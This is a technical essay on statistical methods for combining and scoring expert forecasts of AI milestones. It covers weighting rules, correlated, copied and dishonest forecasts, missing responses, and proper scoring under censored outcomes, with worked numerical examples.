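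Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require every expert to be calibrated. The adversary still controls how the forecasts relate to one another and to the outcomes, but when an expert gives an event a probability of e^(−38), the event can happen only that often.

Their algorithm changes the weights in small steps. On a yes-or-no question, the push on an expert's weight is proportional to

(outcome − aggregate) × her log-odds,

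followed by an adjustment that keeps the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. With equal weights, C's 0.7 and D's 0.2 give an aggregate of 0.43. If the event happens, the push is 0.57 × 0.85 = 0.48 for C and 0.57 × (−1.39) = −0.79 for D, so weight moves from D to C.

The expected regret grows at most in proportion to √T log T, so the regret per question eventually approaches zero. However, this convergence is slow relative to the length of AI records. With 38 questions, √T log T is about 22, or 0.59 per question, while always answering 0.5 gives a logarithmic loss of only 0.69 per question. The full bound also includes a constant and a factor that grows faster than the number of experts.

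Approximate calibration is enough if no forecaster understates the probability of an outcome by more than a constant factor. A forecaster who says 0 when the true chance is 5% breaks this condition, however large the factor. Such answers were common in the 2023 AI Impacts survey.

With stronger assumptions, an analyst can learn to match the all-knowing forecaster from the section on minimax regret. *Learning of Optimal Forecast Aggregation in Partial Evidence Environments* (Babichenko and Garber, 2018) assumes that the experts share a prior and that the evidence consists of conditionally independent pieces. Each expert sees some of the pieces, and several experts may see the same one. The best aggregate is then a weighted sum of the experts' log-odds, adjusted for the prior, with weights that correct for the overlap.

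Whether anyone can learn these weights depends on which evidence each expert sees. In one example, the prior is 0.5 and there are three pieces of evidence, each of which points the right way three quarters of the time. One expert sees the first and second pieces, and the other sees the second and third. If the first and third pieces point to "yes" and the second to "no", both experts say 0.5, but the right answer is 0.75. If all three are reversed, both experts still say 0.5, but the right answer is 0.25. The analyst can't tell these cases apart, however many questions she has seen.

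The analyst can learn the weights when the experts' access to the evidence is varied enough, which requires at least as many experts as pieces of evidence. If the prior and the quality of the evidence also stay the same from question to question, she can estimate the prior from the share of events that happen, but for AI milestones this assumes a fixed random process. If they change, she has to know the prior for each question, and nobody knows these priors for AI milestones.

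*Robust Aggregation of Calibrated Forecasts* (2026) gives a method that needs no outcomes. It assumes only that the experts are calibrated and uses the combinations of forecasts they give. For example, suppose expert D says 0.2 only on questions where expert C says 0.7. Since D is calibrated, a fifth of those events happen, so the analyst can work out before any question resolves that the right aggregate for that pair is 0.2. Apart from errors in calibration, the paper's benchmark is at least as demanding as the best expert in hindsight. But learning from forecasts alone requires many questions whose combinations of forecasts come from a fixed distribution, and the analyst has to trust that the experts are calibrated.

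### From short questions to a distant milestone

Suppose the fourth question in the worked case, on which C says 0.7 and D says 0.2, is about a milestone in 2045. The three earlier, short-term questions favoured C, so Vovk's rule gives 0.59. If AI doesn't reach the milestone, the aggregate loses 0.35 on this question and D loses only 0.04. The guarantee still holds over all four questions, on which the aggregate has lost 1.06 in total and C, still the best expert overall, has lost 0.98.

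The guarantee limits only the sum of the losses, and one question adds at most 1 to that sum. With 169 forecasters, Vovk's bound on the total is 2.56, so the aggregate could get the milestone completely wrong without violating the bound. The milestone's own outcome can't help, because it arrives after the analyst's last forecast of it. Adding more short-term questions doesn't change this, because a guarantee that covers every sequence of outcomes also covers those in which the best short-term forecaster is wrong about 2045.

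An analyst who uses experts' short-term records to weight their long-term forecasts has to assume that skill carries over from one to the other, which is sometimes reasonable. Suppose C expects the length of software tasks that AI can complete to double every four months, D expects it to double every twelve, and both derive all their forecasts from these rates. Questions about next year's AI models then test the same rates that the 2045 forecasts depend on. If the length doubles three times in a year, D can't keep her 2045 forecast without a new argument for it. The evidence is most convincing when the experts explained in advance how their short-term and long-term forecasts were connected.

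Many disagreements about AI can't be settled by scoring short-term forecasts. Tadepalli's objection, for example, concerns the step from automated AI research to AI that outperforms experts in every field. Two people can agree about every benchmark for the next year, and so get the same scores, but disagree completely about that step.

The record may also contain less evidence than 38 independent questions would provide. In a year when AI progress exceeds expectations, anyone who habitually gives high probabilities will do well on most questions, so the 38 results may amount to little more than one observation. The analyst can check whether the leading forecasters also did well on questions that resolved "no", and whether they still lead if she leaves out all the questions about one benchmark or laboratory.

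Giving forecasters equal weight also assumes that their past accuracy is irrelevant. A simple compromise is to choose a probability t that the short-term ranking carries over to the milestone. For C and D, the aggregate is then t × 0.59 + (1 − t) × 0.45, where 0.45 is their simple mean. With t = 0.5, the aggregate is 0.52.

The value of t is a judgement, but some evidence about it will accumulate. *From Many Models, One* (2025), on macroeconomic forecasting, describes a method that keeps separate weights for each forecast horizon and updates them only with losses already observable at that horizon. An AI analyst has no resolved twenty-year forecasts, but she can compare the shorter horizons where she does. If the people who did best on three-month questions also do best on two-year questions, that supports a higher t. If the two rankings are unrelated, she has little reason to expect the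 short-term ranking to hold for 2045.

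## Copied, biased, strategic and missing forecasts

Exponential weights keep their guarantee even if the experts lie or conspire, but they can only be updated when questions resolve. The minimax-regret rules need no track record, but most of their guarantees assume that every expert reports honestly, reasons correctly and has some evidence of her own. People who forecast AI milestones may violate any of these assumptions, and a rule that works despite one violation can still fail under another.

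### Copied forecasts

With a prior of 0.5, multiplying the odds of A's 0.90 and B's 0.30 gives 0.79. Suppose nine of B's colleagues now adopt her 0.30 without looking at any evidence:

| Rule | A and B | A, B and nine copies of B |
|---|---|---|
| Product of odds, prior 0.5 | 0.79 | 0.002 |
| Log-odds pool | 0.66 | 0.36 |
| Mean | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Median | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The copies contain no new evidence, so they shouldn't change the combined forecast. The product of odds counts them as nine more pieces of evidence and gives a near-certainty that AI will miss the milestone. The mean and the log-odds pool have much smaller errors, though both still move most of the way to B. The median moves all the way to B, because most of the forecasts are now copies of it.

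If the analyst knows who copied whom, she can count the ten forecasts as one. But if the ten people started from a prior of 0.5 and worked separately, 0.002 was correct, and merging their forecasts discards nearly all of their evidence.

Similar forecasts don't prove copying. *Contradictory predictions* (Burdzy and Pal, 2019) shows that when two experts share a prior, reason correctly and have different information, the correlation between their forecasts can take any value above −1, up to and including 1. Timing is better evidence. Someone who repeatedly changes their forecast to match another person's a few days after it is published is probably copying, especially if the number is an unusual one such as 0.37. An analyst needs dated individual forecasts to check for this, and surveys rarely publish them.

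### Correlation of unknown strength

Most AI forecasters presumably don't copy, but they read many of the same papers, so their errors are likely to be correlated. If the errors of n forecasts have the same variance s² and each pair has correlation ρ, the error of their mean has variance

s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n.

With 50 experts and a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the mean is 0.31s², about the same as with three independent experts. An analyst who assumed independence would think the mean four times as precise as it is. *On the uncertainty of a combined forecast*, a University of Sydney working paper, gives the same warning about confidence bands that ignore positive correlation.

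*Robust Aggregation of Correlated Information* (de Oliveira, Ishii and Lin, 2021) studies decisions made knowing how reliable each source is but nothing about how the sources are related. It maximizes the payoff that a decision-maker can guarantee, rather than minimizing regret. In its example, patients are equally likely to have Covid or flu, and a treatment is worth 30 to a Covid patient and −20 to a flu patient. A cough occurs in 90% of Covid patients and 50% of flu patients, and a fever occurs in 50% of Covid patients and 90% of flu patients. Averaged over all patients, treating everyone who coughs yields 8.5, and treating everyone without a fever yields 6.5.

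No strategy that uses both symptoms can guarantee more than 8.5. In the worst case, everyone without a fever coughs. Patients with both a cough and a fever are then equally likely to have either disease, and treating them is worth 5 on average. The doctor should therefore treat everyone who coughs, whatever their temperature. De Oliveira and colleagues prove that whenever there are two possible outcomes and two actions, the best single source guarantees as much as any combination.

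When there are more actions to choose from, it can be better to use several sources, each for the comparison it is best at. If a second treatment has the opposite payoffs, basing the Covid treatment on coughs and the flu treatment on fevers guarantees 17, compared with 15 for either symptom alone. Choosing a probability from a list such as 0.1, 0.2 and so on also means choosing among many actions, so one expert might determine whether the answer is above 0.2 and another whether it is above 0.8.

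For an event that either happens or doesn't, de Oliveira and colleagues also show that some optimal strategy never goes beyond the most extreme individual recommendation. Independent evidence can justify going further. For example, if the prior is 30%, two independent forecasts of 50% imply 70%. An analyst who extremizes therefore relies on a belief about correlation. Knowing that all the correlation comes from a shared source, such as one set of benchmarks, doesn't help her, because a shared source can produce any pattern of correlation.

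Following the best source is difficult because nobody knows which AI forecaster that is. De Oliveira and colleagues cite a result that following one source at random is optimal when all sources are equally informative. The mean does at least as well on the Brier score as a forecast picked at random, so this result supports using the mean.

An analyst who is willing to limit the correlation can do better than that. Levy and Razin, in *Combining Forecasts in the Presence of Ambiguity over Correlation Structures*, use a bound a. For each outcome, the joint probability of the experts' evidence is at most a times, and at least 1/a times, what it would be under conditional independence. The combined odds can then be anything from the independent answer divided by a² to the independent answer multiplied by a². For A and B with a prior of 0.5, this gives the following ranges:

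| Bound a | Possible aggregates |
|---|---|
| 1 (independent) | 0.79 |
| 1.5 | 0.63 to 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 3 | 0.30 to 0.97 |

Allowing for correlation widens the range in both directions, because B's evidence might partly repeat A's or might be more informative when combined with it.

A fixed bound protects less as the panel grows. With the nine copies included and a = 2, the range is 0.0005 to 0.007, and a would have to be about 45 for the range to reach 0.79. Levy and Razin prove that the range shrinks to the independent answer if that answer approaches certainty fast enough, so people who believe they have allowed for correlation may act as if they had ignored it. They quote the forecaster Nate Silver, who said his model would have given Hillary Clinton a 99.8% chance of winning the 2016 US presidential election if polling errors in different states had been independent.

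In *A Maximum Likelihood Approach to Combining Forecasts*, Levy and Razin keep only the explanations under which the observed forecasts were most likely, rather than reporting the range. This gives a more definite answer, but it needs a prior and discards other explanations that may be nearly as good. Timmermann reports in *Forecast Combinations* that simple combinations that ignore correlation often beat attempts to estimate the best weights, for reasons that remain poorly understood.

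### Neglected base rates

An expert who has just seen an impressive AI model may forecast from that evidence alone and ignore how rarely comparable milestones arrive on time. *The Surprising Benefits of Base Rate Neglect in Robust Aggregation* (Kong, Wang and Wang, 2024) illustrates this error with a disease that affects 15% of people and a test that is 80% accurate. After a positive result, the chance of disease is 41%, but most people say 80%.

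The error shows in a long record of forecasts. If 15% of a doctor's patients are ill and a test is 80% accurate for both the sick and the healthy, 29% of her patients test positive. If she gives a 0.80 probability of illness after a positive result and 0.20 after a negative one, her forecasts average 0.37, well above the 0.15 who are ill. Forecasts of AI milestones can't be checked this way until the outcomes are known.

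Kong and colleagues describe the error with a number λ between 0 and 1. An expert with λ = 1 uses the base rate fully, and one with λ = 0 ignores it. If two experts have the same λ and conditionally independent signals, the correct combination is

combined odds = A's odds × B's odds × (prior odds)^(1 − 2λ).

With λ = 1, this is the usual division by the prior odds. With λ = 0.5, each expert counts half of the prior, so together they count it once, and the analyst can multiply their odds without knowing it. Her regret is then almost zero, whereas with two perfect Bayesians no rule can guarantee less than 0.0225. With ten experts, each would have to count a tenth of the prior for the analyst not to need it.

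Analysts don't know λ for their experts, so Kong and colleagues suggest assuming 0.7 and using the mean forecast as a guess at the prior, which gives 0.77 for A and B. The regret of this rule is at most about 0.013 above the best achievable for the true λ, whatever that is. The corresponding figure is 0.062 for the mean and at least 0.051 for the average-prior rule, which assumes λ = 1.

They then tested these rules on people's answers in an online exercise. About 57% of the answers did not fit any λ between 0 and 1, and about 19% repeated the base rate, which is the opposite of neglecting it. The mean had the lowest average loss over all the answers. Rules that assumed some neglect did better only on the answers that fitted the model. An analyst who doesn't know what mistakes her experts make therefore has good reason to prefer the mean, despite its poor worst case.

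### Overconfidence

One overconfident expert can move the log-odds pool much further than the mean, but capping extreme forecasts limits this effect. If one expert gives a probability of 0 and another gives 0.90, the pool is 0, but raising the 0 to 0.02 before pooling gives 0.30. This helps if the 0 was careless, but if the expert had proof, the pool was correct at 0 and the cap introduces an error of 0.30.

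Some overconfidence can be detected before any question resolves. When one expert says at least 0.99 and another says at most 0.01, one of them will be badly wrong. A calibrated expert is wrong on at most 1% of the questions where she is that sure, so two calibrated experts can disagree this much on at most 2% of questions. Burdzy and Pal prove a theorem of this kind for experts who share a worldview. For forecasts of at least 0.90 against at most 0.10, the limit is 20%, so milder disagreements are weak evidence of miscalibration. The test can't show which expert is at fault, or whether she is overconfident or lying.

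### False reports

A forecaster might exaggerate how soon a milestone will arrive because she wants regulation or is raising money. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty, but the reward for an honest forecast about 2045 won't come for many years.

Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, study panels of experts who each answer yes or no. Some are adversaries who know the outcome, see the honest experts' answers and coordinate their own. The honest experts are equally reliable, but their answers may be correlated in any way. The loss is the absolute difference between the aggregate and the outcome, so the regrets here aren't comparable with earlier ones.

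If k of the n experts are adversaries, the best rule is a trimmed mean, which discards the k lowest and k highest answers and averages the rest. Its regret is

e(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ),

where γ = k/n is the share of adversaries and e is the chance that an honest expert is wrong. Only the share matters, so enlarging the panel doesn't help if the adversaries grow in proportion.

Suppose a panel of 20 includes two adversaries, the prior is 0.5 and each honest expert is right 80% of the time. Discarding two answers from each end gives a regret of 0.225, compared with 0.20 for a panel with no adversaries. The worst-case regret is 0.28 with no trimming and 0.26 with four answers discarded from each end, so guessing k too low or too high increases regret. In this example, trimming remains the best approach until adversaries make up 37.5% of the panel.

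Guo and Kong show that under the Brier score, an analyst who knows neither the prior nor the experts' reliability can do no better than always answering 0.5, which gives a regret of 0.25, even if every expert is honest. If she knows both, the best rule for the panel of 20 keeps its forecasts between 0.225 and 0.775. Even 20 answers of "yes" produce only 0.775, because the honest experts may all have made the same mistake.

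Their main results don't cover panels that report probabilities, but an invented example shows how the usual rules behave. Nine honest people forecast 0.10, 0.20, 0.25, 0.30, 0.30, 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.60, and some liars all say 1.00:

| Liars | Mean | Trimmed mean, two from each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 1.00 |

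Every two liars move the median up by one place in the ordered list of honest forecasts. As long as liars are a minority, the median can't leave the range of honest forecasts. The trimmed mean resists two liars fairly well, but it was set to discard fewer than four.

The median resists dishonest forecasts best when the honest forecasts near the middle are close together. If five honest people say 0.05 and four say 0.90, adding two liars who say 0.90 or higher is enough to move the median from 0.05 to 0.90. Answers to AI surveys can split this way, as they did in 2023 on full automation of labour.

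The median resists the influence of a minority even when the minority is right. If two employees of a laboratory have seen an unreleased model and honestly forecast 0.95, they affect the median exactly as two liars giving the same number would. The analyst can't distinguish the two cases from the forecasts alone, but requiring written reasons may help.

### Missing forecasts

If A skips the next round and B repeats her 0.30, the mean of the answers falls from 0.60 to 0.30, although neither has changed her mind. The same effect is harder to notice on a large panel. Suppose half of a 100-person panel believes 0.60 and the other half 0.20. In one round, 40 people from each half answer, and the mean and median are both 0.40. In the next, 40 people from the 0.60 half answer but only 20 from the other, so the mean rises to 0.47 and the median to 0.60.

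The analyst can detect this by looking at what the absent people said last time. Here the 20 who dropped out had an average forecast of 0.20, while those who stayed had an average of 0.47. She then has several ways to correct for it:

- Comparing only people who answered both rounds correctly shows no change, but puts the level at 0.47.
- Carrying forward the last forecast of everyone who dropped out restores the mean of 0.40, at the price of using forecasts that may be out of date.
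- Counting each of the 20 remaining low forecasts twice also restores 0.40, provided that they are typical of the missing ones.

None of these works for people who have never answered. If a share r of those invited respond and the mean of their answers is m, the mean for everyone invited lies between rm and rm + (1 − r). With m = 0.35, the range is 0.32 to 0.42 at a response rate of 90%, and 0.04 to 0.94 at 10%, which is roughly the rate in AI Impacts' December 2024 round. Any narrower range assumes that the people who didn't respond resemble those who did.

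### Asking experts to predict one another

An extra question can sometimes supply what the forecasts leave out. Recall the very large panel on which three quarters of the experts say 0.75 and the rest say 0.25. With conditionally independent signals, the event will happen if their shared prior was 0.5, but not if it was 0.7, and the forecasts can't show which. Suppose the analyst also asks each expert what share of the panel will say 0.75. Bayes' rule gives these answers:

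| | Prior 0.5 | Prior 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction by experts who say 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.91 |
| Prediction by experts who say 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| Average prediction | 0.56 | 0.88 |
| Actual share who say 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Event | happens | does not happen |

In both cases, the right answer is the one that is more common than the experts predicted, which researchers call "surprisingly popular". *Robust Decision Aggregation with Second-order Information* (Pan, Chen and Kong, 2023) credits Prelec and others with showing that such questions can identify the truth when the group is very large and its members are alike.

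Pan and colleagues find that asking experts to predict each other's answers helps much less when there are only two experts. In their model, each expert recommends yes or no and gives the probability that the other will say yes. Regret is the shortfall in the chance of a correct decision. If the experts' evidence may be related in any way, the predictions don't help, and regret stays at 0.5. If their evidence is conditionally independent, tossing a coin when they disagree gives a regret of 0.25, and no use of the predictions improves on that. Following the expert who better predicted the other's answer reduces regret only from 0.5 to 1/3. When the two experts are equally reliable and their recommendations always depend on their evidence, the predictions reduce regret from 0.172 to 0.167.

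It is easy to ask the members of a large AI panel to predict each other's forecasts, but copying can make the result unreliable. If nine people copy B's forecast of 0.30 and nobody expects them to, 0.30 becomes more common than predicted, and the method counts the copies as evidence for it.

### Knowing how an expert usually forecasts

The analyst might instead learn how often each expert gives each forecast on questions of the same kind. This requires comparable questions but not their outcomes. Chen and colleagues work out how useful this information is.

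If one expert knows everything the other knows, the analyst can tell which one from the distributions of their forecasts, because better information spreads forecasts further towards 0 and 1. Following that expert gives zero regret. If the experts' signals are instead independent given the outcome, each expert's average forecast equals the prior, which is the only other number the analyst needs to combine the forecasts by Bayes' rule. Regret is again zero. For example, if A and B each average 0.20 on comparable milestones, their forecasts of 0.90 and 0.30 combine to 0.94.

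Knowing the distributions helps only a little when the experts have evidence only about underlying conditions. The best guarantee on regret is then between 0.0225 and 0.0228, compared with 0.0234 to 0.0255 without the distributions. If there is no limit on how the experts' evidence can be related, the distributions don't help. In the example with the chips and the software, both experts always say 0.5, so knowing the distributions leaves the regret at 0.25.

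The obstacle for AI is finding comparable questions. An analyst who treats questions about household robots, mathematics and programming as comparable assumes that the same prior applies to all of them.

### Assumptions about experts

The mean forecast's Brier score is never worse than the average Brier score of the forecasts it combines, whatever the experts are like. Stronger guarantees need the assumptions below. Regret refers to the Brier score unless marked otherwise in the table.

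| Assumption | Guarantee with it | Guarantee without it |
|---|---|---|
| One of two experts knows everything the other knows | Regret 0.0225, or 0 if the analyst knows their usual forecasts | Regret 0.25 |
| Two experts' evidence is independent given the outcome | Regret 0.0226, or 0 if the analyst knows their usual forecasts | Regret 0.25 |
| Correlation stays within a bound a | Odds within a factor of a² of the independent answer | Any probability is possible |
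| Two experts with independent evidence use the base rate fully | Regret 0.0260 for the average-prior rule | Regret within 0.013 of the best possible, for the rule that assumes λ = 0.7 |
| A small enough share γ of yes-or-no answers is false | Absolute regret e(1 − γ)/(1 − 2γ) for the trimmed mean | With too many false answers, nothing beats a constant |
| Fewer than half of the forecasts are false | Median within the range of honest forecasts | Median can be anything |
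| Everyone on the panel answers | Mean of answers equals the panel's mean | Panel's mean between rm and rm + (1 − r) |

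## Scoring an aggregate when few milestones have resolved

An analyst has to compare an aggregator's forecasts of AI milestones with outcomes to tell whether they are any good, since worst-case guarantees don't show this. The comparison is awkward because the forecast is often a probability curve over possible dates, and most of the milestones haven't been reached yet.

### Scores for a whole curve

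The simplest way to score a curve is to choose some dates, calculate the Brier score at each, and add them up. Two invented forecasters, E and F, give these probabilities that AI will have reached a milestone:

| | End of 2026 | End of 2027 | End of 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| F | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

If the milestone arrives during 2028, the outcomes on the three dates are 0, 0 and 1. E's total is 0.09 + 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.43, and F's is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.49 = 0.54.

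The total depends on which dates the analyst picks. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this choice. It is the area under a plot of the Brier score against time, so its unit is years. For someone who is certain of a single date, it equals the error in years. Suppose one forecaster is certain that a milestone will arrive at the start of 2031, and another spreads her probability evenly from the start of 2026 to the start of 2036. If it arrives at the start of 2031, the first scores 0 and the second scores 0.83. If it arrives three years later, the first scores 3 and the second scores 1.73.

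The logarithmic score uses only the probability a forecaster gave to the period when the milestone arrived. Suppose two people both give 2034 a probability of 0.1, but one puts the other 0.9 on 2033 and the other puts it on 2060. If the milestone arrives in 2034, both have a logarithmic loss of 2.30, but their Brier scores, calculated at the end of each year and summed, are 0.81 and about 21. The CRPS therefore suits an analyst who cares how many years a forecast was off, and the logarithmic score suits one who cares most about outcomes that forecasters had nearly ruled out. Metaculus says it uses the logarithmic score partly because it is more sensitive below 10% and above 90%. The site accepts only probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9% on yes-or-no questions to keep losses from becoming infinite, according to its *Scores FAQ*.

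Both scores require more information than most surveys collect. If respondents gave only the dates by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone arriving, the analyst can score those dates directly, without fitting a curve. For a date given at probability *a*, the loss is *a* for each year the milestone arrives after that date, or 1 − *a* for each year it arrives before. Someone whose 10% date is 2030 loses 1.0 if the milestone arrives in 2040 and 1.8 if it arrives in 2028. An expert minimizes her expected loss by giving the date she believes in.

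If a forecaster thinks the milestone may never arrive, her cumulative probability might level off at 0.8. If the milestone does arrive, she is wrong by 0.2 at every later date, and her CRPS grows without limit. The analyst therefore has to stop the score at some date, as is also necessary when a milestone hasn't arrived.

### Milestones that have not arrived

Suppose the analyst scores E and F at the end of 2027, when the milestone has not arrived. E's total is 0.34 and F's is 0.05, so F looks much better. A year later, after the milestone has arrived, the totals are 0.43 for E and 0.54 for F, so E looks better. The ranking also reverses under the logarithmic score. At the end of 2027, this score uses the probability that the milestone would arrive after 2027, which gives losses of 0.69 for E and 0.22 for F. Once the milestone has arrived in 2028, the losses are 1.61 for E and 2.30 for F.

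Statisticians call such a milestone censored at the end of 2027, because all anyone knows about its date is that it is later. An early score of a censored milestone favours whoever forecast a late date. But scoring early is not unfair in itself, as we can see by supposing that E's probabilities were exactly right:

| Situation at the end of 2027 | Probability | E's total so far | F's total so far |
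|---|---|---|---|
| Arrived in 2026 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 1.45 |
| Arrived in 2027 | 0.2 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Not arrived | 0.5 | 0.34 | 0.05 |
| Average | | 0.46 | 0.59 |

Over many milestones like this one, E would already be ahead at the end of 2027, and F would lead only on those still open. The analyst should therefore score every milestone up to the same cut-off, whether or not it has arrived. Taggart, Loveday and Louis (2026), in *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring*, show that the CRPS, the logarithmic score and the loss for percentile dates all remain proper for the part of the forecast before the cut-off. Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, extend the idea to cut-offs that vary at random. They apply the cut-off to the forecast in the same way as to the outcome, then calculate the score.

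Scoring only the milestones that have arrived produces the opposite bias, in favor of forecasts that are too early. Taggart and colleagues simulated 10,000 products that eventually fail. One forecaster made the best possible use of her information, and a second had the same information but always expected failure too soon. Among the 21% of products that failed within four months, the second forecaster had the better CRPS (0.237 against 0.315, where lower is better). When they scored all the products with a six-month cut-off, the first forecaster did better (0.232 against 0.275).

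This bias appears in real AI forecasts. Dillon, in *An examination of Metaculus resolved AI predictions*, found 41 questions that asked for a date, of which seven had resolved. Six of the seven resolved earlier than the median forecast, but this doesn't by itself show that forecasters expected slower progress than occurred, because questions with distant dates could only have resolved by then if they resolved early. Dillon therefore looked at all 41 questions, including the unresolved ones. Forecasters had given eleven of them at least a 25% probability of resolving by then. From the ranges he reports, at least 5.75 of those eleven should have resolved on average, and four did. If anything, forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred, though the sample is tiny.

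A subtler mistake is to score the whole curve for milestones that have arrived, but only the part up to today for the rest. If we scored at the end of 2027, E's forecast for the end of 2028 would count only if the milestone had already arrived, and the right answer would then be 1. She would therefore do best to report 1 for 2028 whatever she believed. The 2021 paper *Survival Regression with Proper Scoring Rules and Monotonic Neural Networks* proves that a published version of the CRPS with this flaw is not proper, and finds similar problems in other common measures.

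The cut-off needs more care when questions open at different times. Suppose forecasters gave the chance of each milestone arriving within three years, for ten milestones in 2022 and ten more in 2025. By the end of 2026, three of the first ten had arrived within their three years, and two of the second ten had arrived. Dropping only the unresolved questions leaves twelve, five of them successes. A forecast of 0.42 for every question then scores better than 0.30, although 0.30 matches the share that arrived in the only group whose three years are over. Kvamme and Borgan (2019), in *The Brier Score under Administrative Censoring*, recommend leaving out every question whose period hasn't ended, including the two successes. In their data from a music streaming service, a program trained without the unresolved customers was biased towards predicting that people would cancel, yet it scored better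 at long horizons than a sound program did.

Medical statisticians often give resolved cases extra weight to make up for unresolved ones. *When Are Scoring Rules Proper?* (Zobolas, Sonabend and colleagues, 2022) shows that the usual version of this correction can favour forecasts that are too early when a study ends before everyone has had the event. Similarly, AI forecasts are nearly always scored before every milestone has been reached. The paper also recommends at least 50 to 100 cases, more than most AI records contain.

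No method can score the part of a curve after the cut-off. Two forecasters who agree up to the end of 2027 get the same score even if one then expects the milestone in 2028 and the other in 2060. No proper score exists for a forecast of the mean date either, because the mean depends on probabilities beyond the cut-off. Rankings can also change as the cut-off moves. In the simulation, a well informed forecaster who expected failures too late beat a less informed but unbiased one at six months, scoring 0.380 against 0.440. At twelve months, the better informed forecaster lost, scoring 0.943 against 0.920. An analyst should publish the Brier score for each date as well as the total, so readers can see which years determined the ranking.

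She must also check that the event in an unresolved question hasn't already happened. Someone who had written many of the AI questions on Metaculus told Dillon he would resolve up to 40 overdue ones within weeks, but eighteen months later he hadn't done so.

### A fair comparison of aggregators

To test whether log-odds pooling forecasts AI milestones better than the median, the analyst should apply both to the same questions, using only the forecasts available on the same date. An aggregate from January 2026 will usually beat one from January 2024, whichever rule produced it, because more has happened by then. Dillon took every forecast a quarter of the way through its question's life, before the answer could become obvious.

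Comparing forecasters who answered different questions depends on correcting for difficulty. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* criticizes ForecastBench, which ranks people and AI systems on their forecasts. The superforecasters answered one set of questions in mid-2024, and the AI systems are answering others. The ranking of new entrants also changed as more questions resolved. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecasters' median in March 2026, but only one was by mid-April. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the result. An analyst comparing aggregation rules can avoid both complaints by giving each rule the same questions and waiting for more of them to resolve.

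Using the same questions also makes the comparison more precise, because she can subtract one rule's score from the other's on each question. The *ForecastBench* paper (2024) gives the extreme case of a model that beats another by the same tiny amount on every question. It is then clear which model is better, even though both models' scores may vary widely between questions.

Detecting a small difference between two aggregators takes many questions. If the difference in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.05 per question, the average difference over 38 independent questions has a standard error of 0.008. Kairosis, the weighting method based on change points, improved the mean Brier score by 0.006. Detecting an improvement of that size at two standard errors would take about 280 questions.

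The analyst should fix each rule, including its half-life, cap or learning rate, before she knows the outcomes. If she tries twenty equally good rules on 38 questions and their errors are independent, the luckiest will look about 0.015 better than it is. An AI model in the aggregator may also have learned the answers to old questions in training. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes the gold standard as forecasting unresolved questions and waiting for the outcomes. For milestones decades away, the analyst can at least publish the rule and its forecasts now.

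### Simple baselines

A complicated aggregator is worth using only if it beats simple ones. The plain median of the latest round is a natural baseline, since it ignores track records and earlier rounds. Another is a trend line, which extends a measured quantity, such as the length of software tasks that AI can complete, to predict whether it will pass the milestone's threshold in time. To get a probability, the analyst can count how often similar extrapolations were far enough off in the past to change the answer. This assumes that the future will resemble the past, but the baseline is useful even if that assumption is wrong, because it can reveal that the panel does no better than a simple extrapolation.

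The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers 169 forecasters and 38 resolved questions, only some of which are about AI. Individual forecasters did no better than a rule that predicted no change or one that extended the current trend, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

For a milestone, predicting no change means giving a probability of 0, which gets a perfect Brier score every year until the milestone arrives. On a list of mostly distant milestones, this rule will score well for a long time. The list should therefore include milestones that forecasters consider likely soon. The logarithmic score is also a useful check, because a single arrival gives the rule an infinite loss.

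### One surprise, many milestones

One surprise in AI progress can decide many questions at once, so counting them as separate tests overstates the evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute highlighted four AI benchmarks, and AI did better than expected on all of them. Superforecasters had given those outcomes probabilities between 2.3% and 20.1%. The chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 if they were independent, but could have been as high as 2.3% if they shared a common cause.

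The usual remedy is to calculate the error by groups of related questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), on tests of language models, gives this formula, written here for differences d between two aggregators' scores on n questions:

(clustered error)² = (ordinary error)² + (1/n²) Σ (dᵢ − d̄)(dⱼ − d̄)

Here d̄ is the average difference, and the sum covers every ordered pair of different questions in the same group. If the same aggregator tends to score better on the questions in a group, the products are mostly positive and the error grows.

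Suppose there are twelve questions, four each about mathematics, software and robots. A new aggregator's Brier score is 0.10 lower than the median's on every mathematics and software question and 0.05 higher on every robot question, so the average difference is −0.05. The ordinary standard error is 0.02, which makes the improvement look convincing. The standard error clustered by subject is 0.04, because there are effectively only three results, two good and one bad. Three groups are also too few for the clustered error to be reliable.

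Choosing the groups takes judgement. Grouping by subject misses a surprise that affects all of AI, and if one surprise moves every milestone, there is only one group and no way to estimate the error. The analyst can then only report how the comparison came out in each period and wait for a period in which progress is slower or faster. ForecastBench acknowledges that its tests treat questions as independent, but expects little harm because its questions come from many different fields, which isn't true of a set of questions only about AI.

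Repeated forecasts of one event are an extreme case because they all share an outcome. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) repeats its analysis of Metaculus data with only the first or only the last of each set of updates to check for this effect. The same check works for aggregators. If a rule scores best only when every update is included, its lead may come from a few questions with many forecasts.

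### Averages over a question's life

When forecasters revise at different times, their scores need to take timing into account. Suppose G and H both give a milestone a probability of 0.30 at the start of a year. After four months, news justifies raising it to 0.80. G updates at once, H updates after ten months, and the milestone arrives at the end of the year. Both final forecasts have a Brier score of 0.04, but averaged over the year, G's score is 0.19 and H's is 0.42.

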